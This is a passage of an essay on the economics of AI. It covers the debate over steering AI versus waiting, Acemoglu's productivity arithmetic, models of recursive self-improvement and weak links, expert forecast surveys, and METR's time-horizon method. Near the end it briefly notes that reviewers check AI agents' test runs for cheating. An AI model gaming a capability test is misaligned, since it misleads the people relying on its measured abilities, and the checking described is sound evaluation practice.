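He had a stronger reply to the point about foresight. He said that Japanese, South Korean and, to some extent, German carmakers redesigned jobs to create many new tasks when they introduced robots, while American companies did not. If he is right, employers make much of the choice after the invention, when they decide how to organise work around it. A mill owner would have had that choice even if Watt had predicted nothing. Smith had already disputed the Japanese example in his review, pointing out that manufacturing wages in Japan had been falling since the early 1990s. Those wages could have fallen for other reasons, but the example does show that new tasks don't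 guarantee higher pay.

Acemoglu thinks voters should steer AI. In a debate collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he argued that if AI will shape a democratic society's future, democratic institutions should decide its direction. This settles who has the right to choose, but voters would have the same trouble as experts in telling which tools help workers.

Smith's objection is therefore strongest against grants and prizes, which require somebody to pick promising tools in advance. It is weaker against public purchasing, because a school or hospital can try out a finished product before buying more of it. It barely applies to the tax proposal. Smith himself prefers wage subsidies funded by taxes on capital income, and he noted that these would reward inventors for creating tools that make workers worth hiring. In practice, that is close to what Acemoglu, Autor and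 Johnson want from the tax code. Tadepalli also found the policies on market incentives coherent, although he would call them redistribution.

### What would have to be measured

To steer AI using evidence, a government would need to know whether a given use of AI adds tasks for people or removes them, which is hard to tell from adoption figures. For example, by June 2024 almost 80% of US patent examiners had used at least one of the patent office's AI search features. Acemoglu and his co-authors would count these features as pro-worker if examiners use them to make comparisons that were previously infeasible, but not if they merely do the same work faster, and the 80% figure is consistent with either. A useful study would compare examiners with and without the features, record what they did with the time saved, and then follow hiring and pay.

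Studies of single tools can produce results quickly. In 2024 a Chinese delivery platform gave hearing-impaired couriers a chatbot that spoke to customers for them. Researchers found that these couriers had received worse reviews than others with similar experience, and that their reviews improved with the chatbot. This is good evidence that the tool expanded what they could do, but little evidence about the pay of couriers in general.

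National statistics detect new work much more slowly. The job title "data scientist" dates from 2008, but US statistical agencies did not recognise the occupation until 2018. By 2024, 246,000 people worked in it. A faster count of new job titles would help, but only alongside data on pay. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery. This work was arguably new but required little scarce expertise. Ride-hailing apps brought many more people into driving, while the average earnings of taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67% of the economywide average in 2000 to 55% in 2018.

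The labour share also needs careful interpretation. If a company's value added rises from $10 million to $12 million and its wage bill from $6 million to $6.6 million, the labour share falls from 60% to 55% even though workers earn 10% more in total. Economists also disagree about the national figure. Acemoglu and his co-authors report a US decline from 58% to 52% between 1981 and 2016, while Cowen, in an interview with Acemoglu, put the decline at only two percentage points, from 62% to 60%, after counting pay in company shares. Acemoglu had said earlier in the interview that automation clearly lowers the labour share within firms and industries, but that its effect on the whole economy is more complicated. The national figure moves too slowly, and for too many reasons, for a government to judge one type of AI by it.

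The most realistic approach is probably to run trials early and adjust the policy later. Officials could test a tool in only some hospitals, expand its use if nurses took on more skilled work, and check a few years later whether their pay and employment had risen. The case for steering would be much stronger if those early results predicted the later ones, and if differences in how similar employers designed jobs around the same AI had lasting effects on workers. If the early results did not predict the later ones, Smith would be right that the people steering were guessing. And if companies already adopted worker-helping tools whenever these were more productive, there would be little market failure to correct.

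Steering could also stop being worthwhile if AI becomes too capable. New tasks help workers only while people do them better or more cheaply than machines. Acemoglu and his co-authors consider AGI distant, but he told Cowen that models had advanced faster than he expected when he estimated AI's effect on productivity. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) presents a model in which the benefits of steering grow at first as technology reduces the value of labour, then shrink past a critical threshold, where the best policy shifts towards redistribution.

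## The case for waiting and responding to problems as they appear

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, doesn't want governments to steer AI or write special rules for it in advance. But he said on a podcast from Cato, a libertarian think tank, that he hoped AI would be a defining technology of the age, as the steam engine was of the 1830s. He objected to "We Must Act Now" because its signers admit they don't know what AI will do, yet want policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing", as he put it in a post that Axios quoted.

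Cochrane had made the same argument against Daron Acemoglu in an earlier essay, part of which is reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*. Acemoglu had written that disrupting complex social and economic relations has unforeseen consequences, and that people urgently need to pay more attention to the next wave of innovation. Cochrane agreed that disruption has unforeseen consequences, but argued that regulators can't do anything useful in advance about what nobody can foresee, and that institutions should instead "detect and remedy problems as they occur".

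### Why acting early can cost more than it saves

A government that acts early may help the wrong people. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* gives the example of wage or training subsidies for radiologists, whom many people expected AI to replace. The money would have gone to a group that turned out not to need it.

Early rules may also protect companies from competition. Cochrane pointed out that AI developers have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on models and data centres, and would lose that money if newcomers could build on their ideas. They therefore have a reason to ask for rules that newcomers would struggle to meet. He wants economists to follow their usual procedure of documenting a market failure, showing how a regulation would fix it, and considering how the regulation might fail. Acemoglu and his co-authors have begun to do this in their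 work on pro-worker AI, but the statement doesn't name any market failure.

Policies to protect jobs can backfire too. Cochrane noted that about 2.5 million Americans lose a job every month and 2.6 million find one. In his view, displaced workers most need an employer willing to hire, and employers hire less readily when the law makes firing expensive. This is a good argument against restricting layoffs, but a much weaker one against paying people an income while they look for work.

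Finally, governments find it hard to undo their mistakes. *The negative feedback loop that could "doom" AI* says that the US environmental review law delayed the Trans-Alaska Pipeline in the 1970s, and that half a century later reformers are still "only nibbling" at the law's edges. Waiting avoids the risk of being stuck with a bad law and still lets a government regulate later.

Whether these costs outweigh the benefits depends on how long a late response takes. Waiting is cheaper when:

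chance of harm × yearly cost of the harm × years until help arrives < cost of acting early

Suppose an early policy would cost the economy $10 billion a year for five years, or $50 billion in all, and there is a 20% chance of a harm that would cost $40 billion a year until the government dealt with it. The expected cost of waiting is then $8 billion for each year of delay, so waiting costs less as long as the government responds within about six years. If the chance of harm is 50%, the government has to respond within two and a half years. This calculation assumes that the early policy would prevent all of the harm, which favors acting early, and that the harm would stop as soon as the government responded, which favors waiting.

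### Steam engines, nuclear power and aeroplanes

In his post, Cochrane said he was glad that no policymaker had steered the steam engine. On the podcast, he said mechanised textile production created many jobs and gave everybody cheap clothes, but acknowledged that skilled weavers who competed with the new looms lost wages. The economist Brad DeLong, commenting on Smith's essay about the statement, wrote that he fears a much faster version of the collapse in demand for hand-textile labour between 1775 and 1850. The history of steam is therefore good evidence that a country can gain enormously from a technology nobody steers, but it gives little reason to expect displaced workers to recover. Parliament could have supported the weavers without interfering with the mills.

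Cochrane's second case is nuclear power. He said governments shut it off for a generation because of vague fears, which left the world with expensive electricity and a worse climate problem. He said much the same about Europe and genetically modified food. Such losses are easy to overlook because official statistics don't include power stations that were never built. In both cases governments stopped people from using a technology, so the cases are relevant to a proposal, which the podcast's host, Ryan Bourne, attributed to at least two of the signers, to make developers convince regulators that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. They are less relevant to larger unemployment benefits, which don't stop anyone from using AI. Cochrane also accepted that governments had done well to fund some basic research and to promise to buy mRNA vaccines in advance.

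His third case is Europe, where he said "preemptive dirigisme" was killing the technology industry. A Substack essay, *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions*, says more specifically that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016 to protect consumers, increased market concentration. But it also says that people understood the relevant technologies well by then. If so, the regulation shows that officials can write bad rules even after waiting. That is a reason to worry about rules for AI, which people understand less well, but little reason to expect later rules to be better.

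Aviation is a better example for Cochrane. *Cochrane's Law*, a post by the blogger chandsooran, quotes him asking whether a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rule book for the Boeing 737 without ending air travel. The actual rules came from experience. According to Gizmodo, early pilots who forgot to lower their landing gear were likely to have an accident, and the industry installed warning systems after such accidents. The article calls this "a heavy price to pay" and notes that aviation later moved towards preventing accidents before they happened.

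Learning from accidents also worked because people could see them. A crash is obvious within minutes, and investigators can examine the wreckage. Job losses from software are much harder to spot, since unemployment figures don't record whether software was the cause.

Even obvious harm doesn't guarantee a quick response. The Adam Smith Institute's *We do rather love this debate over AI and regulation* argues that societies regulate technologies after they become popular, and points out that British drink-driving law did not cover cars until 1925 and that drivers did not have to pass a test until 1934. But cars had been on British roads since the 1890s, so a government that handled AI the same way would respond decades late.

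### McAfee's alternative statement

In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, Andrew McAfee, who has written with Erik Brynjolfsson about technology and work for 15 years, said he wanted to sign but objected to "upstream governance", meaning creating new rules and institutions before anyone knows what AI's effects will be. He argued that those effects might be modest, that existing institutions might cope with them, and that some of the new measures might be bad ideas. He also wondered how many signers of the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments would still defend it.

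McAfee is not sceptical about AI's power. He said he had copied the statement's first paragraph, but he actually changed "may become" to "is likely to become". In the second paragraph he put the gains in living standards first and removed both the comparison with the Industrial Revolution and the reference to large-scale job displacement. The third paragraph contains the main disagreement:

| "We Must Act Now" | McAfee's version | What changes |
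|---|---|---|
| "Economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now" | The same, with "So" in front | Nothing: the same people must act, just as urgently |
| "to understand the economics of transformative AI" | The same | Nothing |
| "to build the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" | "to build the capabilities" | He drops new rewards and limits, and asks for the ability to act |
| "needed to steer AI" | "needed to respond quickly and effectively" | People react to AI's effects instead of choosing its direction |
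| "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society" | "to the challenges it will bring" | He sets no goal for the technology itself |

McAfee still wants people to act now, because a government can't respond quickly with capabilities it hasn't built. An unemployment office needs staff, working software and legal authority before the layoffs start. Mani Basharzad, by contrast, argued in *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (2026) that governments should do nothing until there is clear evidence of widespread economic harm.

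But "capabilities" is as vague as "guardrails". The Argument's proposal to prepare automatic stabilisers would make it more concrete. These are programmes, such as unemployment insurance, that pay out more without a new law when people lose their jobs. They work whether AI or a financial crisis causes the job losses, and nobody has to predict which occupations will suffer.

Programmes such as unemployment insurance cover only some kinds of harm. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* describes the American programme as temporary and partial income support for people who lose a job through no fault of their own. A graduate who can't find a first job hasn't lost one, and so generally gets nothing. If companies use AI mainly to avoid hiring, even a well-prepared unemployment office would be unable to help many of the people harmed.

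### Smith's reason for not signing

Noah Smith worried that the organisers might follow the statement with a second one containing specific policies, and he expected few people to notice who had signed only the first. By signing the first, he would be lending his name to proposals he had never seen. He said he would consider signing if the organisers added specifics.

DeLong shared this suspicion. In his experience, people who begin by insisting that "we must do something" usually have a specific measure in mind that they can't yet win support for. Even so, he wasn't sure he would have refused to sign a statement with so little in it.

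Signers can publicly oppose any later proposal they dislike, or try to change the text beforehand, as Acemoglu did. But a correction from one economist would probably get far less attention than a list of Nobel laureates, so Smith's concern is reasonable. It supports being careful about what one signs, but it doesn't show that governments should wait, since someone who wanted a huge new jobs programme could have refused to sign on the same grounds. Smith did separately suggest that inaction might be the right economic policy, while calling for action on the security threat from AI.

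Politicians could also use the signatures to support their own proposals. The Substack essayist expected them to ignore the statement's caveats and notice only its urgency, and listed a moratorium on data centres and a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, among the ideas already in circulation. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a moratorium in March, before the statement. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, reported the day after the statement's release that the idea was going mainstream among House Democrats. Sixteen laureates saying "act now" could still increase support for it.

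### Whether governments could respond in time

Anton Korinek argues against waiting because AI may not give societies decades to adapt, whereas earlier technologies did. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, he argued that societies need a strategy and working institutions before the transformation is under way. According to Darden, the business school where he teaches, AGI arrives within two to five years in the fastest of his scenarios. He considers this scenario the closest to what the leading AI companies predict.

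McAfee doesn't expect an unprecedented economic transformation by 2030, and Cochrane said productivity growth always takes longer to arrive than people think. DeLong thought the change might take 10 years but noted that about 30 years had been normal since 1870. A government that needs five years to respond would have plenty of time if the transformation took 30 years, but if it took five, the help would arrive at the end.

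American politics gives little reason to expect a fast response. A reader of McAfee's post objected that Congress had done nothing about social media's harms to children in well over a decade. According to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), AI's effects on workers were barely on the federal agenda until 2026, and the many proposals since then amount to "a soup, not a plan". In an interview with Lindsey, *The future of innovation, with Andrew McAfee* (2026), McAfee discusses how interest groups block innovation, and the same groups could presumably block an emergency programme.

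Acting early doesn't by itself ensure that help reaches displaced workers. More than 60 years ago, American lawmakers expected trade to displace workers and set up Trade Adjustment Assistance to help them. *Lessons from past policies to support displaced workers in era of AI* (Leibenluft, 2026) found that the programme failed to reach many of the people it was meant for. A law is of limited use if nobody checks whether displaced workers are getting help.

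### What would show that waiting had failed

People who want to respond later need timely data even more than people who want to steer now, because they have no other protection against harm they failed to predict. Such harm may barely change the unemployment rate. Cochrane cited a rate of 4.1% as a sign that the labour market was healthy, but in a US labour force of roughly 170 million, 300,000 graduates who looked for work and found none because of AI would raise the rate by less than 0.2 percentage points. Graduates who gave up looking wouldn't count as unemployed. Brynjolfsson similarly told Lichtenberg that the danger shows up only in data by age and exposure to AI, not in headline figures.

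Cochrane is sceptical about paying for more research. He thinks economists are terrible at understanding completely new technologies, and he asked what market failure was holding the research back. His first point applies mainly to forecasts, and a policy of responding to events still needs someone to record them. For statistics, the standard answer to his question is that anyone can use a published figure for free, so private companies have little reason to produce a complete count and give it away.

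Cochrane expects some people to lose their jobs and find others, so job losses alone would not show that waiting had failed. Waiting would have seriously failed if displaced workers still earned much less than similar workers several years later, even after help had arrived. It would also have failed if the data showed the harm clearly and Congress took two years to act. Most states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, so a two-year delay would leave many people without support for about a year and a half.

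Comparing places that acted early with places that waited would be most informative, and California may make this possible. On the podcast, Bourne described an order by Governor Gavin Newsom telling state officials to review early warning signs of labour market disruption and possible policy responses. Cochrane ridiculed the options under consideration, which included subsidised employment and worker-owned businesses. If California adopts some of them and its displaced workers recover faster than similar workers elsewhere, without a slowdown in hiring or the use of AI, the states that waited will have made a mistake. If employers there hire less and displaced workers do no better, Cochrane will have been right.

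## Why forecasts of AI's economic effects differ so much

How long a government can safely wait depends on how fast AI will change the economy, and published forecasts of this differ by a factor of more than 200. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews the range. Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is near the bottom, with AI adding about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. In an OECD study, the projected gain is 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in labour productivity growth in the countries most exposed to AI. The highest figure is from Anton Korinek, who has described an economy with AGI in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year.

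The forecasters at the two ends had different technologies in mind. Korinek assumed AGI, while Acemoglu worked from what AI could do in about 2023, so both could be right. But people who agree about the technology also produce very different forecasts, because they disagree about whether AI will speed up research and how much the tasks that still need people will slow everything else.

### Acemoglu's estimate

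Acemoglu's method in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) comes down to one multiplication:

rise in total factor productivity = share of output in affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

If a bakery spends 5% of its budget on bookkeeping and AI makes bookkeeping 20% cheaper, the bakery can produce the same bread for 1% less. Acemoglu made the same calculation for the whole US economy. He started from an estimate that AI could help with about 20% of work tasks, weighted by pay, and assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, which gave him 4.6% of output. To estimate the saving, he averaged the results of two studies, one of writing tasks and the other of the customer-support workers with a chat assistant. The average was 27% of labour costs, or 14.4% of all costs, since labour makes up just over half of the total.

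Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years. Doubling either input doubles the result:

| Share of output affected | Average cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07 points |
| 9.2% | 14.4% | 1.32% | 0.13 points |
| 4.6% | 28.8% | 1.32% | 0.13 points |
| 9.2% | 28.8% | 2.65% | 0.26 points |

Doubling both inputs raises AI's contribution to only about a quarter of a point a year. Even with the saving doubled, AI would have to affect more than a third of output to add a full point. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and calculated a gain of about 0.7 points a year, ten times his estimate. They also noted that the gains would probably be temporary unless AI automated the production of new ideas, which the multiplication leaves out.

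Acemoglu has since changed his view a little. He told Guggenheim in July 2026 that the acceleration in AI's capabilities around the turn of the year had surprised him, especially in coding. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that AI would do 40% or 50% of entry-level jobs within a couple of years, which Acemoglu still thought unrealistic. But he had no doubt that AI could do a tenth of tasks or jobs within ten years, and he said the disruption would be huge.

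Guggenheim summarised this as a forecast of 10% job displacement, but Acemoglu was describing what AI can do, and employers may not use it for everything it can do. If AI did take over tasks worth 10% of output, with the cost saving he assumed in 2024, productivity would rise by only 1.44% over ten years, or about 0.14 points a year. Yet 10% of American jobs is roughly 16 million. It is therefore consistent to expect both a great deal of disruption and hardly any extra growth.

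### How growth could become very fast

In Acemoglu's calculation, AI produces a one-time cut in the cost of certain tasks. Growth gets much faster in models where the economy uses AI's output to make more machines or better AI.

The simplest argument for much faster growth doesn't depend on new inventions. A company that buys more machines today usually needs more workers to run them, and the supply of workers is limited. If machines could do all the work, including building other machines, that limit would disappear. If such an economy could double its stock of machines every five years, output would also double every five years, growing about 15% a year. Trammell and Korinek reviewed the models and concluded that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research. Automating research would make this happen sooner, but might not be enough to cause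 it.

Other economists have concentrated on research because AI might automate it first. Tom Cunningham, one of the organisers of "We Must Act Now", led a group that worked out when AI research would keep speeding up without any more people or computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers can train an equally capable AI system with less computing power. Their central equation adds two effects:

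strength of feedback = direct effect of better algorithms on further progress + (effect of better algorithms on AI's capabilities × effect of those capabilities on further progress)

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. The direct effect is usually well below 1, because researchers find the easy improvements first. The part in brackets is the new effect, in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps find still better algorithms. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates by itself, but if it is below 1, progress slows unless companies keep adding researchers or computers.

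Suppose the direct effect is 0.3. A 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.5% more capable, and AI that is 1% more capable finds improvements 0.8% faster. The total is 0.3 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.7, and each time efficiency doubles, its growth rate falls by about 19%. Now suppose AI becomes a much better researcher, so that the 0.8 rises to 2 and nothing else changes. The total becomes 1.3, and each doubling raises the growth rate by about 23%. A fairly ordinary disagreement over how much AI helps researchers can therefore produce forecasts of either stagnation or explosive growth.

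Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether AI progress was sustaining its own acceleration, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. They calculated that this would happen if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Reports from AI engineers suggested that the actual figure had been around 9% since coding agents appeared. The feedback was therefore too weak, but the researchers saw plenty of evidence that it was strengthening. The 9% is a rough figure based on engineers' accounts of their own productivity, so I would not put much weight on the exact gap.

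Faster AI research also won't necessarily make the economy grow faster. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI might become much better at improving AI without improving as much at the broader work that most businesses need. Research could also run short of data or computing power for experiments.

Other forecasters are more confident. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In its simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors lead to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a roughly 50% chance that improvements in software alone could sustain the acceleration. That figure is a judgement, since nobody has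 observed an economy with automated AI research.

### Why the slowest tasks might limit growth

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, expects AI's capabilities to keep rising very fast but doubts that the economy will keep up. He is on leave at The Anthropic Institute, the AI company's research arm, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*, so his employer is not an obvious reason for the doubt. He argues that production depends on its "weak links", the tasks that remain slow or scarce when everything else improves. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

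Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put this into an equation. Imagine that AI could suddenly perform some set of tasks in unlimited quantities, while nothing else changed:

output afterwards ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s)) ^ (σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is those tasks' share of GDP. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With σ near zero, unlimited accounting would not help a hospital that is short of nurses. With σ at 1 or above, unlimited output of any one task would make total output unlimited.

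Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. If σ is 0.5, unlimited free software raises GDP by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti then consider all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. The gain depends heavily on σ:

| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | Rise in GDP from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3 and round the first result to 18%. Economists who fully agree about what AI will be able to do can therefore still differ by a factor of twelve in their estimates of what it would be worth.

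The equation gives the size of the gain but not how long it takes to arrive. A 19% gain adds about 1.8 percentage points a year if it arrives over ten years, and 0.6 points if it takes thirty. The faster rate would be a remarkable boom, about 26 times Acemoglu's estimate. Even the weak-links argument is therefore compatible with quite fast growth if AI spreads quickly.

Jones and Tonetti built a model in which automation produces ideas and the ideas allow more automation, and ran it with two rates of improvement in machines. If machines improve as they have across American private business, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been at a constant growth rate. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040 if machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry. Incomes then become infinite around 2060, unless some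 essential tasks always need people.

The historical evidence supports forecasts of slower change. The Conversable Economist blog's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, even with electrification, cars and the internet. But for part of the historical evidence, Jones and Tonetti relied on a measurement they themselves call "heroic", asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks industries had automated in which years.

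Critics mostly object to the timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because automation will come sooner than Jones allows. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a reason for delay: people will still have to check the work, so even if AI does 99% of it, the last 1% holds back the rest.

That last 1% would constrain growth less than it might seem over the next few decades. If σ is 0.3, unlimited output in 99% of the economy would make total output about seven times larger. Spread over twenty years, that increase would add more than 10 percentage points a year to growth. A permanent weak link limits output, but the limit may be very high, and the equation allows an economy to approach it quickly.

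### What economists and forecasters expect

The most detailed survey comes from the Forecasting Research Institute and its partners. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average.

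Researchers asked economists for forecasts under three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% probability, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

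The median forecasts for annual US GDP growth, averaged over the five years to each date, were:

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even in a world where AI outperforms people at most things, the median economist expects only about one extra percentage point of annual growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, gives the economists' reasons. They expected businesses to take a long time to reorganise, as happened with electricity and personal computers, and they pointed to shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. The extra point of growth would still make the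 economy 25% larger by 2050 than in the overall forecast.

Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become. But Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among their experts about long-run outcomes remained when everyone considered the same level of capability.

Part of that difference may still come from disagreement about capability. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at *most* tasks, and respondents had to imagine which tasks remained. In Jones and Tonetti's equation, with σ at 0.3, unlimited output of 95% of tasks makes the economy 3.6 times larger, while unlimited output of all tasks removes any limit on its size. Two people who pictured slightly different sets of remaining tasks could therefore give very different answers.

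The sample also has weaknesses. Only about 3% of the experts the researchers contacted completed the survey, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group of famous economists. The probabilities respondents gave for rapid AI progress also predate most of 2026. The forecasts that assume rapid progress should be less out of date, because they don't depend on how likely respondents thought it was.

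Surveys about jobs show more division. Half of the Wall Street Journal's panel of 16 economists, which included Acemoglu and David Autor, predicted no net change in jobs, according to MIT's *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (2026). The published tally gives only the direction of the net change, so an economist who expected ten million people to lose jobs and ten million to find new ones would count as predicting no change. In a mid-2026 survey of economists by Indeed Hiring Lab, 52% expected AI to be at least a mild drag on US employment over the next year and 35% expected a net gain. Nearly all respondents expected AI to raise productivity within three years.

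Business leaders' forecasts of AI's effect on jobs have a short and poor track record. According to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026), 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year, but only 14% reported a reduction in 2026. The share expecting cuts over the following year then rose to 39%.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, expects much faster progress in AI than the economists do. One milestone it forecasts is when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the "Q1 2026 Timelines Update". In the "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026, all the authors considered it likely that AI able to replace the best human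 AI researchers would arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

The economists gave a 14% probability to a somewhat less extreme outcome at a date two years later. The group's main evidence was an estimate, unavailable to the economists when they answered, that AI had already accelerated research at one company. But the update concerns capability and, unlike the survey, doesn't forecast GDP. An economist could accept every date in it and still predict growth of 3.5% by arguing that weak links would limit AI's effect on the economy.

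The wording of a question can also shift forecast dates by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, discuss a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation also requires businesses to deploy the technology, but 69 years seems far too long for deployment alone, which suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

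### Comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution

"We Must Act Now" says AI could bring a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time ...". The next day, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested an impact perhaps ten times as large, Guggenheim reported. Neither claim specifies a unit for measuring the size of the impact.

Growth during the Industrial Revolution was slow by modern standards. Economic historians generally put growth in British output per person at around 0.5% a year in the early nineteenth century and a little over 1% by mid-century. Ordinary American growth of 2% a year is faster than that, even without AI. At that rate incomes double in 35 years, whereas in Britain they took roughly a century to double from 1760.

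A fairer comparison is with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose British output per person doubled in that century but would have grown by only 0.2% a year without industrialisation. It would have risen by 22% anyway, so industrialisation left it about 64% higher than it would otherwise have been. For AI to raise American incomes 64% above where 2% annual growth would take them, income per person would have to grow by an average of about 7% a year for ten years, or 4.5% a year for twenty.

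Very few of the forecasts reach the growth described in the signed statement. The median economist's forecast for rapid AI progress falls short of it, as does Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, though their faster simulation reaches it. In the survey, economists' combined forecasts imply a 10% chance that GDP growth to 2030 would exceed about 6.4% a year if AI progress were rapid. They gave rapid progress a 14% chance, so the probability of such growth by this route is between 1% and 2%. The signers wrote "could", and even a chance that small makes their sentence true. Most economists expect much slower growth to 2030, though the statement doesn't set that deadline for the economy.

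### What to look for by 2028

The AI Futures Project has made the easiest forecast to check. It will have been wrong if leading AI companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2028 and no government or company has deliberately slowed the work.

AI companies already have, or could collect, the figures needed to check Cunningham and colleagues' estimate. The researchers ask companies to publish the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the split of research spending between people and computing, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. If the 9% figure rises past 15%, AI progress should speed up even without faster growth in staff or computing power. If progress doesn't speed up then, the model has left out an important bottleneck.

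The productivity gain Acemoglu forecasts is too small to detect by 2028, but the assumptions behind it can be tested by then. He assumes that companies will profitably use AI for tasks worth 4.6% of output. If that share has reached 10% or 15% by 2028, his figure was too low, whatever the productivity statistics show. Studies of companies' AI use could also measure whether the average saving on those tasks is nearer 14% or 30%.

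One way to test the weak-links argument is to measure total spending, on both people and software, for an activity that AI has made much cheaper. Suppose the price of translation halves. If customers order 40% more of it, total spending falls by 30% and the money goes to things AI has not made cheaper, as Jones and Tonetti would expect. If orders triple, spending rises by half, which would mean that tasks are easier to substitute for one another than they assume. A result from one activity would prove little, but the same result across many would be strong evidence about σ.

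GDP will be harder to interpret. If growth averaged 2.4% in 2025 and 2026, it would have to average 3.9% over the next three years to match the economists' forecast of 3.3% a year over the full five years if AI progresses rapidly. Growth of about 2.5% in 2027 and 2028 would count against that forecast only if AI had become as capable as the rapid scenario describes. Otherwise, the economists' views about the effects of such AI would remain untested.

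Some disagreements will last well beyond 2028. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, an economy that eventually automates every task follows almost the same path for the next 75 years as one that never automates the last 3%.

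## Whether tests of AI capability can predict economic change

Forecasts of fast growth assume that AI will become much more capable, and economists can observe capability sooner than anything else in the dispute. They would like to use capability tests as a leading indicator, as they use building permits to anticipate construction. This requires a score that keeps its meaning from year to year and a known relationship between the score and later changes in workplaces. Researchers have made a lot of progress on the score but very little on the relationship.

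### Measuring AI in hours of human work

Most tests report a percentage of correct answers, which is hard to relate to the work employers pay for. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring AI systems by how long their tasks take humans. A system's time horizon is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The AI itself typically works several times faster than the humans.

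METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled contractors attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people need 60, 120 and 240 minutes, the task counts as 120 minutes.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Software grades the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
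3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^k)

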